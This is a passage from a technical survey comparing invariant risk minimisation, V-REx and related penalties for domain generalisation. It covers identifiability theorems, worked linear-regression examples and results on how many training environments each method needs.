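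- The inputs include all direct causes of Y.
- The environments differ only by interventions on the inputs. The equation for Y, including the variance of its noise, stays the same.
- For each input, there are three environments that fix it at three different values.
- The predictor is linear, and its mean squared error is the same in all environments.

Under these assumptions, the predictor's coefficients equal the causal coefficients, so they are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of Y.

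The proof adapts one by Peters and colleagues for invariant causal prediction. Suppose some coefficients are wrong. Let Xⱼ be an input with a wrong coefficient that causes none of the other inputs with wrong coefficients, and let α be the error in its coefficient. In an environment that fixes Xⱼ at x, the prediction error is αx plus terms whose distribution does not depend on x. The risk is therefore a quadratic function of x with leading coefficient α². A quadratic takes any value at most twice, so three different values of x cannot all give the same risk unless α = 0.

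Two values may not be enough. In the regression above, fixing X2 at x adds b²x² to the risk, so the values 1 and −1 give the same risk for every b. Adding a third value, such as 2, forces b = 0. The theorem requires only the mean square of the residuals to match across environments, whereas invariant causal prediction requires their whole distribution to match. But the theorem needs three environments per input, or 60 for 20 inputs, and each must hold one input constant, which is rare in naturally collected data.

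The second theorem does not assume linearity and allows any predictor that outputs a probability distribution for Y. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, which means that only the true distribution minimises its expected value. Y must also be equally hard to predict at every input, meaning that the lowest achievable expected loss is always the same. Finally, the risks must be equal across all possible interventions on the inputs. Under these conditions, the predictor outputs the true distribution of Y given its causes at every input.

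To see why, consider an intervention that sets the whole input to one value x. The causal rule has the lowest possible risk in this environment, and that risk is the same for every x because all inputs are equally hard. A predictor that gives a different answer at x has a higher risk there than the causal rule. If its risks are equal across environments, it has a higher risk than the causal rule in all of them, so it does not satisfy the REx principle.

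The argument uses a separate environment for every possible input. For images, every example in a given environment would be the same picture. Continuous inputs require infinitely many environments. Krueger and colleagues offer the theorem as insight into the principle, not as a practical guarantee. The theorem still distinguishes REx from ERM, because ERM's solution depends on how much data each environment supplies, even in this setting.

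Later theorems make weaker assumptions about the environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) assumes that Y is linear in the inputs and that the causal predictor has the same squared error in every environment, but it does not require linear relations among the inputs or particular interventions. Instead, it requires a system of quadratic equations to have only one solution, which means that no other linear predictor has equal risks across environments that are as low as those of the causal one. This condition is very general, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

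Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give a more concrete condition in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*. Their objective is MM-REx with the squared error and a linear predictor. Each environment adds random perturbations to the inputs but leaves the equation for Y unchanged, and hidden variables may influence both the inputs and Y. They show that only the causal coefficients give equal risks when a weighted average of the perturbations in some environments exceeds a weighted average in others in every direction. Two environments can therefore be enough, whatever the number of inputs, if one perturbs the inputs more strongly than the other in every direction.

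They also describe a case where equalising the risks has more than one solution. Three environments each perturb a different one of three inputs, with variance 1. After a suitable change of coordinates, the error in the predictor's coefficients is (u₁, u₂, u₃), and the part of the risk that differs between environments is u₁² in the first, u₂² in the second and u₃² in the third. The risks are equal when these squares are equal, which happens along four lines through the causal solution. Unless least squares already gives the causal coefficients, some other point on these lines has a lower risk, so choosing the lowest risk doesn't recover the causal solution. Adding a fourth environment with no perturbation leaves only the causal solution, because all three squares must then be zero.

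### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the label's distribution given the input unchanged. If environments differ only in this way, the full input is already an invariant representation, so IRM does not favour any other solution over the ERM one. Krueger and colleagues argue that REx can still help, especially when a model is too simple to do well on all inputs. ERM gives most weight to common inputs, whereas penalising unequal risks gives more weight to inputs that are rare in training but may be common later.

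The V-REx paper gives the example of a model that must predict whether an item is cheap or expensive from inputs that don't distinguish the two. Suppose that mistaking a cheap item for an expensive one has a loss of 1, the opposite mistake has a loss of 3, and expensive items make up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other. ERM and group DRO both always predict "cheap", with risks of 0.3 and 0.6 in the two environments. If all items become expensive, the risk rises to 3. The risks are equal across environments only if the model predicts "expensive" with probability 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.75 for any proportion of expensive items. Equalising the risks therefore protects against extreme shifts in that proportion, but it raises the risk in the first training environment from 0.3 to 0.75.

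To test the claim on images, Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST that keep the changing link between colour and label and add another difference between the training environments:

- **Class imbalance:** the share p of digits from 0 to 4 varies.
- **Digit imbalance:** they remove the digits 0 and 5 and vary the share p of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7. The balance between the two classes can then stay the same.
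- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and the share p of the first version varies.

At p = 0 the two training environments share no values of the manipulated feature, and the environments become more similar as p rises to 0.5. With the IRM paper's settings and three runs per point, V-REx was more accurate than IRMv1 in all three versions.

Those settings might have suited V-REx better, so they also drew 340 random combinations of hyperparameters for each value of p. The search covered network width, weight decay, learning rate, training length, penalty strength (from 100 to 1,000,000) and the step at which the penalty takes full effect. A run counted as a success if its test accuracy was above 50% and below its training accuracy. The second condition excludes degenerate rules such as "the opposite of the colour", which do better in the test environment than in training.

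For small p, IRMv1 never succeeded. V-REx succeeded in 4.4% of the 340 combinations with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% with colour imbalance at p = 0.2. At high p, IRMv1 succeeded more often than V-REx, because V-REx produced degenerate rules more often.

The search makes it unlikely that poor settings alone explain IRMv1's failure under strong covariate shift. It is much weaker evidence that V-REx would work in practice. 50% accuracy is a low threshold when a classifier using only the digit can reach 75%, and someone without test data could not tell which 7 of the 340 combinations to use.

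### The square root of the variance

Xie and colleagues noticed that V-REx does not follow exactly from the robust-optimisation argument behind MM-REx. Their method, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), replaces the variance with its square root:

minimise mean risk + λ · (standard deviation of the risks).

RVP's objective is also a worst case over weighted sums of risks, but it keeps the weights as a whole within a fixed distance of equal weights rather than bounding each weight from below. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest weighted sum within that distance is the mean risk plus a multiple of the risks' standard deviation.

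Xie and colleagues describe RVP as equivalent to MM-REx. The equivalence is exact for two environments, with λ = 1 + 2k, but with more environments the matching λ depends on the predictor. For example, risks of (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) have the same standard deviation, but the largest risk exceeds the mean by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. MM-REx therefore penalises one bad environment more heavily than two.

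Taking the square root of the variance matters when λ is finite. In the regression with X1 and X2, the standard deviation of the risks is 0.1b², and RVP gives b = 10/(13 + λ). For large λ, making b ten times smaller requires a λ about ten times larger, whereas V-REx requires one about a thousand times larger. Wang and colleagues prove that for MM-REx, under their condition on the perturbations, the distance between the best predictor and the causal one similarly shrinks at least in proportion to 1/(1 + mk). They also show that gradient methods can find this best predictor even though the objective is not convex.

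RVP's rule is to set λ to 1.96/√n, where n is the number of training environments. If these environments are random draws from a larger population, the objective is then an approximate upper confidence bound on the average risk in that population. For three environments, λ is 1.132. The rule relies on the central limit theorem, which gives a poor approximation with only three draws, and the bound is on the average risk, not the worst-case risk. In the two-environment regression, the rule gives λ ≈ 1.39, which reduces the coefficient on X2 only from 0.77 to 0.70.

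Eastwood and colleagues interpret the same kind of objective as a quantile. If risks are normally distributed across environments, the risk in a new environment stays below the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation with a probability set by that multiple. But reducing b to 0.1 in the regression takes λ = 87, far beyond any multiple that corresponds to a realistic probability. Removing a spurious feature and bounding the risk in a typical new environment can therefore require very different penalty strengths.

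On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RVP with λ = 1.132 was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than ERM. The standard deviations across repetitions were mostly larger than these gains, and Xie and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached during training. On a second benchmark, VLCS, they found no consistent improvement.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) describes an older method with a similar name. It penalises the variance of predictions or losses among examples that share a label and show the same object, rather than the variance of risks across environments, so it needs no environment labels.

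### Penalties as total variation

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) places both penalties in the total variation framework from image processing. The total variation of a function adds up the size of its gradient over its domain. Engineers minimise it to remove noise from images, because this smooths small fluctuations while keeping sharp edges.

Lai and Wang assume that each environment has its own classifier, which turns IRMv1's sum of squared gradients over environments into an integral over classifiers, a squared form of total variation. This requires that the environment affect the risk only through the classifier and that the representation be uncorrelated with the environment. The second condition comes close to assuming that IRM has already succeeded. The connection between V-REx and total variation is only an analogy, based on variance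 also measuring how much the risk changes.

The squared form lacks the edge-preserving property, so Lai and Wang propose averaging the unsquared gradient sizes and then squaring the average. They hope this makes the risk constant over whole groups of environments. In six simulated settings with known environments, the new penalty improved accuracy in the worst test environment by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over IRMv1, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation over ten repetitions.

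They also prove that their objective can match the worst-case risk over all environments only if the penalty strength λ varies with the representation. For each representation, the right λ makes the penalty equal to the difference between the worst-case risk and the average risk. Calculating this λ requires knowing the worst-case risk in advance, so the theorem explains why a single fixed λ can fail but gives no way to choose a better one.

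## Which differences between environments each penalty can use

In the 2019 regression, where the noise in Y varied between environments, IRMv1 removed X2. V-REx removed X2 from a similar regression in which only the noise in X2 varied. The two examples belong to the same family:

X1 = noise with variance v1

Y = X1 + noise with variance vy

X2 = Y + noise with variance v2

Each environment is defined by the values of the three variances, and the predictor is t1·X1 + t2·X2. At infinite penalty strength, each penalty becomes a constraint, and the solution is the predictor with the lowest total risk among those that satisfy it. In this limit, the whole family can be solved by hand.

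### The two conditions

Let a = t1 + t2 and b = t2. X1 affects the prediction both directly and through X2, so its total weight is a. The noise in Y and the noise in X2 affect the prediction only through X2, with weight b. Subtracting Y from the prediction leaves the error

(a − 1)·X1 + (b − 1)·(noise in Y) + b·(noise in X2).

The three parts are independent, so the risk is

(a − 1)²v1 + (b − 1)²vy + b²v2.

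V-REx requires this quantity to be the same in every environment.

IRMv1 requires that rescaling the prediction would not help, which for the squared error means that the average product of the prediction and its error is zero. This gives

a(a − 1)v1 + b(b − 1)vy + b²v2 = 0 in every environment.

In both conditions, each variance has a multiplier that depends only on the predictor. If one variance changes and the other two stay fixed, its multiplier must be zero:

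| Variance that changes | IRMv1 requires | V-REx requires |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | a = 0 or a = 1 | a = 1 |
| vy | b = 0 or b = 1 | b = 1 |
| v2 | b = 0 | b = 0 |

The penalties differ most when the label noise vy changes between environments. IRMv1 then still allows b = 0, which drops X2, whereas V-REx requires b = 1. IRMv1 also requires the terms that do not change between environments to add up to zero. V-REx does not constrain these terms, so minimising the total risk determines them.

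The next table gives the predictor with the lowest total risk in each case. Where several variances change, we assume that they change independently and that there are enough environments to force each multiplier to zero separately.

| What varies | IRMv1 chooses | V-REx chooses |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | X1 alone | X1 alone |
| v1 | both features, as ERM does | both features, as ERM does |
| vy | X1 alone if v2 > v1/4; otherwise sometimes mostly X2 | X2 alone |
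| v1 and v2 | X1 alone | X1 alone |
| v1 and vy | X1 alone | X2 alone |
| vy and v2 | X1 alone | no predictor has equal risks |
| all three | X1 alone | no predictor has equal risks |

### Why the choices differ

When only v1 varies, both penalties leave the ERM solution unchanged. That solution, a = 1 and b = vy/(vy + v2), does not depend on v1, so it is the best regression in every environment. This is covariate shift, so the data contain no sign that X2 is unreliable, and more environments of the same kind would not help. With vy = v2 = 1, the predictor gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and has a risk of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. If v2 later rises to 100, the predictor's risk rises to 25.25, while the risk of X1 alone stays at 1.

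In the 2019 example, v1 and vy are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other, and v2 is always 1. Predicting from X1 alone gives risks of 10 and 20, which V-REx penalises. Predicting from X2 alone gives a risk of v2 = 1 in both environments. The V-REx penalty therefore moves the ERM coefficients from (0.0625, 0.9375) to (0, 1), which removes the weight on X1, the causal feature. If an intervention then reverses the sign of Y in the equation for X2, with v1 = vy = 10, this predictor's risk is 81, higher than ERM's 74.

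Whether V-REx has made a mistake here depends on which environments come next. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the risk of using X1 alone grows without limit as vy grows, while the risk of using X2 alone stays at v2. X2 is therefore better for a user who wants stable performance and expects only v1 and vy to change, while X1 is better for a user who wants the causes of Y or expects the equation for X2 to change. The training data give no basis for choosing between them, because the equation for X2 is the same in both environments.

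IRMv1 also relies on more than a change in label noise in this example. Suppose v1 stays at 10 in both environments while vy still changes from 10 to 20. The condition on vy allows b = 1, and the remaining terms then require

a(1 − a)v1 = v2.

Since a(1 − a) is never larger than 1/4, this has a solution only if v2 is at most v1/4. Here v2/v1 = 0.1, and the better of the two solutions has coefficients of about (−0.11, 1). Its risk is 1.13 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for X1 alone, so IRMv1 selects it. IRMv1 chose X1 in the original example only because v1 changed along with vy.

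This solution cancels the effect of the noise in X2. That noise adds v2 to the variance of X2 but nothing to its covariance with Y, so the best multiple of X2 is slightly below 1 and depends on vy. Subtracting a small multiple of X1 lowers the variance of the prediction by v2 more than it lowers its covariance with Y. The best multiple of the resulting prediction is then exactly 1 for any vy. Because all the variables are Gaussian, the average label given the prediction equals the prediction in both environments. The predictor is therefore invariant in the full sense of IRM, so replacing IRMv1 with the original two-level problem would not exclude it.

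When vy and v2 vary independently, V-REx could equalise the risks across environments only if b were both 1 and 0, so no predictor has equal risks. With a very large penalty strength, V-REx selects the predictor with the smallest variance of risks, almost regardless of its accuracy.

IRMv1 also fails if vy and v2 change in proportion. If both are 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, with v1 fixed, the best regression has coefficients (0.5, 0.5) in both environments, because b = vy/(vy + v2) depends only on the ratio of vy to v2. This regression incurs no IRMv1 penalty and has lower risk than X1 alone, so IRMv1 selects it over X1 alone. V-REx also selects it, because its risks of 0.5 and 1 are as close together as possible.

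### Comparison with published results

Eastwood and colleagues list the solutions with equal risks for all seven combinations of changing variances. Six agree with the V-REx column above. The exception is when only v1 varies, where they give X1 alone if vy is smaller than v2 and X2 alone if vy is larger. If vy and v2 are equal, they count X1, X2 and every weighted average of them as equally good.

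Here, equal risks require only that a = 1, which leaves a risk of (1 − b)²vy + b²v2. The list compares this risk at b = 0 and b = 1, but it is lowest at b = vy/(vy + v2). With vy = v2 = 1, each feature alone has a risk of 1, and their average has a risk of 0.5. The paper's summary table also marks both IRM and V-REx as able to recover the causal predictor, under further assumptions, when only v1 changes. In this regression, neither method recovers it unless Y has no noise of its own or X2 is infinitely noisy.

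They also simulated the case where only v2 varies. They fixed v1 = 1 and vy = 2, drew the noise level of X2 at random for each of 1,000 environments, and generated 200,000 samples per environment. Their method minimises a chosen quantile of the risks. As the quantile approached 100%, the coefficients approached (1, 0), the values the calculation gives for any method that equalises risks.

*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states a proposition that both IRMv1 and V-REx can learn invariant features in a linear model without a graph, though on graphs their solutions are not unique and some use spurious features. The non-graph model is the regression above, with a term added to the equation for X2. This term differs between environments, while X1 and the noise in Y do not change. The proposition therefore matches the case where only v2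 varies and does not cover changes in label noise.

Wang and colleagues also prove that both penalties remove X2 when it is unrelated to Y. They minimise only the penalties in their proof, but determining the coefficient on X1 also requires the total risk, as in the earlier regressions.

### Two environments with several solutions

With too few environments, a penalty can keep a spurious feature even when the right variances change. Let vy = 1 in both environments, and let (v1, v2) be (1, 2) in one and (2, 1) in the other. Both v1 and v2 vary, so according to the table both penalties should choose X1 alone.

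For V-REx, subtracting one risk from the other gives

(a − 1)² = b².

This equation describes two straight lines, a = 1 + b and a = 1 − b, which cross at the predictor that uses only X1. On both lines the risk in each environment is 3b² + (1 − b)², which is smallest at b = 0.25. V-REx therefore has two equally good solutions, with coefficients (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25).

For IRMv1, subtracting the two conditions gives a(a − 1) = b². Substituting this into either condition gives 4b² − b = 0, so b is 0 or 0.25. Four predictors have zero penalty: the null predictor, X1 alone, and two with b = 0.25. The best of the four has coefficients of about (0.81, 0.25).

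| Predictor | Coefficients | Risks in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.68 and 0.52 |
| IRMv1 | (0.81, 0.25) | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| V-REx, either solution | (1, 0.25) or (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| X1 alone | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 |

The V-REx solutions have the same risk in both environments because they are equally sensitive to v1 and v2, whose sum is 3 in both. When vy = 1, their risk is (v1 + v2 + 9)/16, which is lower than that of X1 alone if v1 + v2 is below 7. If v2 rises to 100 while v1 = 1, their risk is about 6.9, and the IRMv1 solution's risk is about 6.8.

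A stronger V-REx penalty does not solve this problem. Up to λ = 96, the objective has a single minimum, and the weight on X2 falls from 0.4 to 0.25 as λ increases. Above 96, the minimum splits into two. The weight on X2 stays at exactly 0.25 in both, and increasing λ further only moves the weight on X1 from 0.75 towards 0.5 in one and towards 1 in the other. The two minima are equally good under the objective, so the starting point of training determines which one is reached. In the earlier V-REx regression, by contrast, the weight on X2 kept shrinking slowly towards zero.

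Adding a third environment with (v1, v2) = (1, 1) makes both penalties select X1 alone again. One of the other environments differs from it only in v2, which forces b = 0, and the other differs only in v1, which leaves X1 alone as the best choice. A third environment with (1.5, 1.5) would not help, because its variances also add up to 3 and every solution found above still satisfies the conditions. The same is true of any number of additional environments whose variances add up to 3.

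### Equations and unknowns

The general rule compares the number of equations with the number of unknown coefficients. For a linear predictor with d features and m environments:

- **IRMv1** gives one equation per environment, m in total. If they are independent, they leave a set of solutions with d − m dimensions.
- **V-REx** requires m risks to be equal, which gives m − 1 equations and leaves d − m + 1 dimensions. The total risk then selects the best predictor in this set.

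With 20 features and three environments, the set of predictors with zero penalty normally has 17 dimensions under IRMv1 and 18 under V-REx. Because these sets are so large, the predictor with the lowest risk in each will usually use spurious features if they are informative.

When there are as many equations as unknowns, the solutions are usually isolated points. Each equation is quadratic, so d equations in d unknowns can have up to 2^d solutions. In the example with two features and two environments, IRMv1 had the maximum of four. Accidental solutions normally disappear once the equations outnumber the unknowns, which takes at least d + 1 environments for IRMv1 and d + 2 for V-REx. V-REx needed only three environments in the example because vy was fixed. Its equations then contained only the squares (a − 1)² and b², and two independent equations force both to be zero.

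For IRMv1, this count is lower than the 2d environments that the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires at rank 1. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because one risk gradient that is not orthogonal to a wrong predictor is enough to rule that predictor out. However, the equation count applies only to typical environments and gives no guarantee for a particular set.

Fewer environments can also be enough, depending on how they differ. A single equation such as (a − 1)² + b² = 0 determines both unknowns, because a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. This helps V-REx whenever v1 and v2 both increase from one environment to the other. In one such case, (v1, vy, v2) is (10, 20, 1) in the first environment and (20, 20, 2) in the second. V-REx selects X1 alone, with a risk of 20 in both. IRMv1 selects coefficients of about (−0.11, 1), with risks of 1.13 and 2.25. In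 the 2019 example, by contrast, IRMv1 found the causal feature and V-REx did not.

Eastwood and colleagues show how to choose interventions so that equal risks identify the causes with relatively few environments. Only the effects of Y need interventions. One baseline environment where all inputs have mean zero, plus one environment for each effect of Y where that effect is shifted by a constant, are enough. If an effect that influences no other input has the wrong coefficient, shifting it by z adds z² times the squared error in the coefficient to the risk, so the risks cannot be equal. The proof then repeats this step for the other effects, working backwards through the causal order. It assumes a predictor without an intercept, since an intercept could offset part of the shift. The other inputs only need to vary enough to separate their influences, as in ordinary regression. With 20 inputs,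 five of them effects of Y, this takes six environments, compared with 60 under the V-REx paper's theorem. The label noise must still be the same in every environment.

### V-REx when label noise varies

Krueger and colleagues tested this weakness in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They repeated the IRM paper's 20-feature regressions with the same settings and seven trials for each version. When the noise in X2 varied, V-REx was about as accurate as IRMv1, with mean squared errors of at most 0.008 in the coefficients. When the noise in Y varied, it was much less accurate:

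| Version with varying noise in Y | IRMv1 error | V-REx error |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden variable, causal coefficients | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| No hidden variable, non-causal coefficients | 0.10 | 19.2 |
| Hidden variable, causal coefficients | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Hidden variable, non-causal coefficients | 0.10 | 46.7 |
| No hidden variable, rotated features | 0.039 | 7.8 |
| Hidden variable, rotated features | 0.051 | 8.4 |

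The rotated versions mix causal and non-causal features, so they have a single error for all coefficients. In the unrotated versions, nearly all of V-REx's error comes from the coefficients on effects of Y, which should be zero. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, in which V-REx keeps X2 when vy varies.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. This reduced the errors on non-causal coefficients to about 1 when the noise in Y varied, which is still ten times IRMv1's error. But when the noise in X2 varied, the correction raised errors from below 0.01 to between 0.8 and 1.4.

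The two-feature regression shows why this correction fails. The variance of Y is v1 + vy, and predicting from X1 alone has a risk of vy, so its corrected risk is −v1. This differs between environments whenever v1 does, so V-REx penalises the causal rule even if the label noise is constant. Always predicting zero has a corrected risk of zero in every environment, so it incurs no penalty. The right amount to subtract would be vy, but estimating it requires knowing how well the causes predict Y, which is part of what the method is supposed to find out.

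Differences in noise between inputs can cause the same problem as differences between environments. Krueger and colleagues describe a classification task with three possible inputs, A, B and C. A second environment changes how often each label occurs at C, and a third changes how common A is relative to B. V-REx gives each label a probability of 50% at C, because the risk would otherwise depend on the label frequencies there. IRMv1 does the same.

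Suppose label 1 has a probability of 99% at A and 75% at B in every environment, so the lowest possible cross-entropies are 0.06 and 0.56. IRMv1 keeps the correct probabilities, because only the proportions of A and B differ between environments. V-REx requires the average losses at A and B to be equal, because otherwise the risk would change with those proportions. The loss at B cannot go below 0.56, so V-REx must raise the loss at A to that level, for example by predicting 57% there instead of 99%. The V-REx penalty is the same whether the high loss at B comes from a poor fit, which training could improve, or from label noise, which it could not.

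V-REx can still perform well when the amount of noise varies. Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated robot-control tasks, where random movement changes both the distribution of inputs and the amount of noise. They added copies of one or two state variables to a noisy observation of the state, multiplying the copies by 1 and 2 in the two training environments and by 3 at test time. The copies were more informative than the noisy observation, but their relation to the reward changed with the multiplier. V-REx did better than IRMv1 and ERM on two tasks, averaged over ten runs, with settings chosen on a third task. Krueger and colleagues suggest that its robustness to covariate shift outweighed the problem of unequal noise, but the experiment does not establish this because they did not vary the two factors separately.

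## How many environments are needed (from 2020)

Counting equations and unknowns suggests how many environments a penalty needs, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular set of environments is enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a threshold on the number of environments for classification, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

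### A Gaussian model

The label Y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

Z1 = Y·μ + noise with variance σ² in each dimension

Z2 = Y·μₑ + noise with variance σₑ² in each dimension

All the noise is Gaussian and independent. The mean μ and variance σ² are the same in every environment, so Z1 contains the invariant features. The mean μₑ and variance σₑ² depend on the environment, so Z2, which has dₛ dimensions, contains the spurious features. The learner receives only an input X, which combines Z1 and Z2 through a function that is the same in every environment and loses no information. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so a failure cannot be due to small samples.

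If a Gaussian feature has mean Y·a and variance v, the log-odds of Y = 1 are 2a/v times the feature, plus a constant that depends on how common each label is. The best classifier on Z1 therefore has coefficients 2μ/σ² in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this classifier the optimal invariant predictor. It has the lowest worst-case risk if μₑ and σₑ² can take any values in new environments.

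Their Theorem 5.1 covers linear mixing and linear representations:

- If there are more than dₛ training environments, then under "mild non-degeneracy conditions" every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores Z2.
- If there are at most dₛ environments and their means μₑ are linearly independent, some representation that uses Z2 also satisfies the constraint, and its risk is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

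Under Corollary 5.2, IRM's solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments exceeds dₛ, the number of spurious dimensions. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of pixels or other raw inputs. With three invariant and six spurious dimensions, the corollary requires seven environments, while the 2019 theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires ten for a representation of rank 3.

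### How a spurious feature passes the test

The proof of the second part builds a spurious feature whose best coefficient never changes. It looks for a direction p in the space of Z2 such that

pᵀμₑ = k·σₑ² in every training environment,

for some constant k. This gives one linear equation per environment, with dₛ unknowns, so a solution exists whenever there are at most dₛ environments with linearly independent means. The feature pᵀZ2 then has mean Y·kσₑ² and, if p has length 1, variance σₑ². Its best coefficient is 2kσₑ²/σₑ² = 2k everywhere. The feature's distribution differs between environments, but the best classifier on it does not. Adding it to Z1 therefore satisfies the constraint and lowers the risk, because the feature carries information about the label.

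Take two spurious dimensions and two environments, with means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and variances 1 and 2. The direction p = (1, 2)/√5 satisfies both equations:

| Environment | Mean of Z2 for Y = 1 | Variance | Mean along p | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Third, added later | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1.342 | −2.683 |

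Suppose the two labels are equally common and there is one invariant feature with mean Y and variance 1. The optimal invariant predictor is then right 84.1% of the time in every environment. Adding pᵀZ2 raises accuracy to 86.3% in the first environment and 88.2% in the second, so IRM selects the larger representation. The predictor that uses this representation is right only 64.2% of the time in the third environment.

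Adding the third environment to training rules out this representation, because the best coefficient in that environment is −2.683 instead of 0.894. No other spurious predictor replaces it in this example, so IRM selects the invariant feature alone.

### Why one more environment than spurious dimensions may not be enough

The first part of the theorem has a gap when there are exactly dₛ + 1 environments. One of its non-degeneracy conditions, on the variances, requires a ratio to differ between at least two environments. This ratio depends on how each environment's mean can be written as a combination of the others. With dₛ + 1 environments, there is only one linear relation among the means, which makes the ratio the same for every environment. The condition can hold only with at least dₛ + 2 environments.

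The gap matters because a predictor can combine invariant and spurious features into one output. Let the predictor be aᵀZ1 + bᵀZ2, with equally common labels. It satisfies the IRM constraint when its variance given the label is twice its mean for Y = 1, which gives

σₑ²‖b‖² − 2bᵀμₑ = 2aᵀμ − σ²‖a‖².

The right-hand side is the same in every environment, so the invariant features, however many there are, contribute only one unknown to the equations. Adding the dₛ coefficients in b gives dₛ + 1 unknowns. With dₛ + 1 environments, an isolated solution with b ≠ 0 can therefore still exist.

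For example, let Z1 have mean Y and variance 1, and let Z2 be one-dimensional, with mean Y and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2Y and variance 3 in the other. With two environments and one spurious dimension, the corollary implies that IRM will succeed. But the predictor 2.41·Z1 + Z2 satisfies the constraint in both environments. For Y = 1, it has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. It is right 90.4% and 93.1% of the time, compared with 84.1% for Z1 alone, so IRM selects it. If the sign of Z2's mean later flips, the predictor's accuracy falls to 70.6% and 55.5%. Adding a third training environment in which Z2 has mean −Y and variance 1 rules this predictor out.

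The practical difference is small, since dₛ + 2 still grows linearly with the number of spurious dimensions. In a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM improved at about the predicted number of environments. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed almost perfect accuracy in training. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed, but it did far better with more than six. Training was unstable, though, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty strength and learning rate carefully.

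### Predictors that use only spurious features

A spurious feature that adds a little accuracy might do limited harm. Theorem 5.3 shows that IRM can also prefer a predictor that ignores the invariant features altogether. With at most dₛ environments and linearly independent means, the predictor based on pᵀZ2 alone satisfies the constraint. It makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

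σₑk > ‖μ‖/σ,

provided that the labels are not too unbalanced. Each side of this inequality is the distance of a predictor's mean from zero, in standard deviations.

In the two-dimensional example, the left-hand side is 0.447 in the first environment and 0.632 in the second. If the invariant feature has mean 0.4·Y instead of Y, its accuracy is 65.5%, while the accuracy of pᵀZ2 is 67.3% in the first environment and 73.6% in the second. In the third environment, pᵀZ2 is right only 9% of the time.

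Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated how often this happens when the environments' means are random. With spurious variance 1, k was close to √(dₛ − E), where E is the number of environments. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions of typical strength, the purely spurious predictor therefore keeps its advantage until there are about 90 environments.

### V-REx and the full gradient

The same construction works against V-REx if all environments have the same spurious variance. The feature pᵀZ2 then has the same distribution given the label in every environment, so adding it to Z1 leaves the risks equal. For example, if the spurious means are (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other, and the variance is 1 in both, the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives a feature with mean 0.707·Y and variance 1. Adding it to the invariant feature with mean Y raises accuracy from 84.1% to 89.0% in both environments.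 The V-REx penalty is zero for both predictors, so V-REx does not select the invariant one at any penalty strength.

If the variances differ, Rosenfeld and colleagues choose p so that pᵀμₑ is proportional to the standard deviation σₑ instead of the variance. The classifier based on pᵀZ2 then has the same error rate in every environment, and if it is accurate enough, it has a lower V-REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor. This second result assumes that the risk counts classification errors, which people cannot train on directly. Both results concern failure with too few environments and do not show that V-REx succeeds with more.

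Rosenfeld and colleagues also use a different penalty from IRMv1 in this analysis. They penalise the squared length of the full gradient, which has one component per classifier coefficient, whereas IRMv1 uses a single derivative per environment. For a given representation, the full gradient is the stricter test, because errors in separate coefficients can cancel in the single derivative.

With a hard constraint, however, the same linear predictors pass both tests, as Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues implies. The threshold therefore applies to IRMv1 in this model, but only at infinite penalty strength. At finite strength, the two objectives can have different solutions.

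### Methods that need fewer environments

If two environments contain enough information to identify the invariant features, the threshold is a weakness of IRM rather than a limit set by the data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on the same Gaussian model. Its methods look for the invariant features directly, then train a classifier.

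The first method, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs of examples with Y = 1 within each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only along spurious directions. ISR-Mean finds these directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which a set of points varies. It then keeps only the directions in which the averages do not vary and runs ordinary ERM on those.

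ISR-Mean needs dₛ + 1 environments, enough for the differences between their averages to span all dₛ spurious dimensions. In the example where IRM failed with two environments and one spurious dimension, the averages of (Z1, Z2) are (1, 1) and (1, 2). They differ only in Z2, so ISR-Mean discards Z2.

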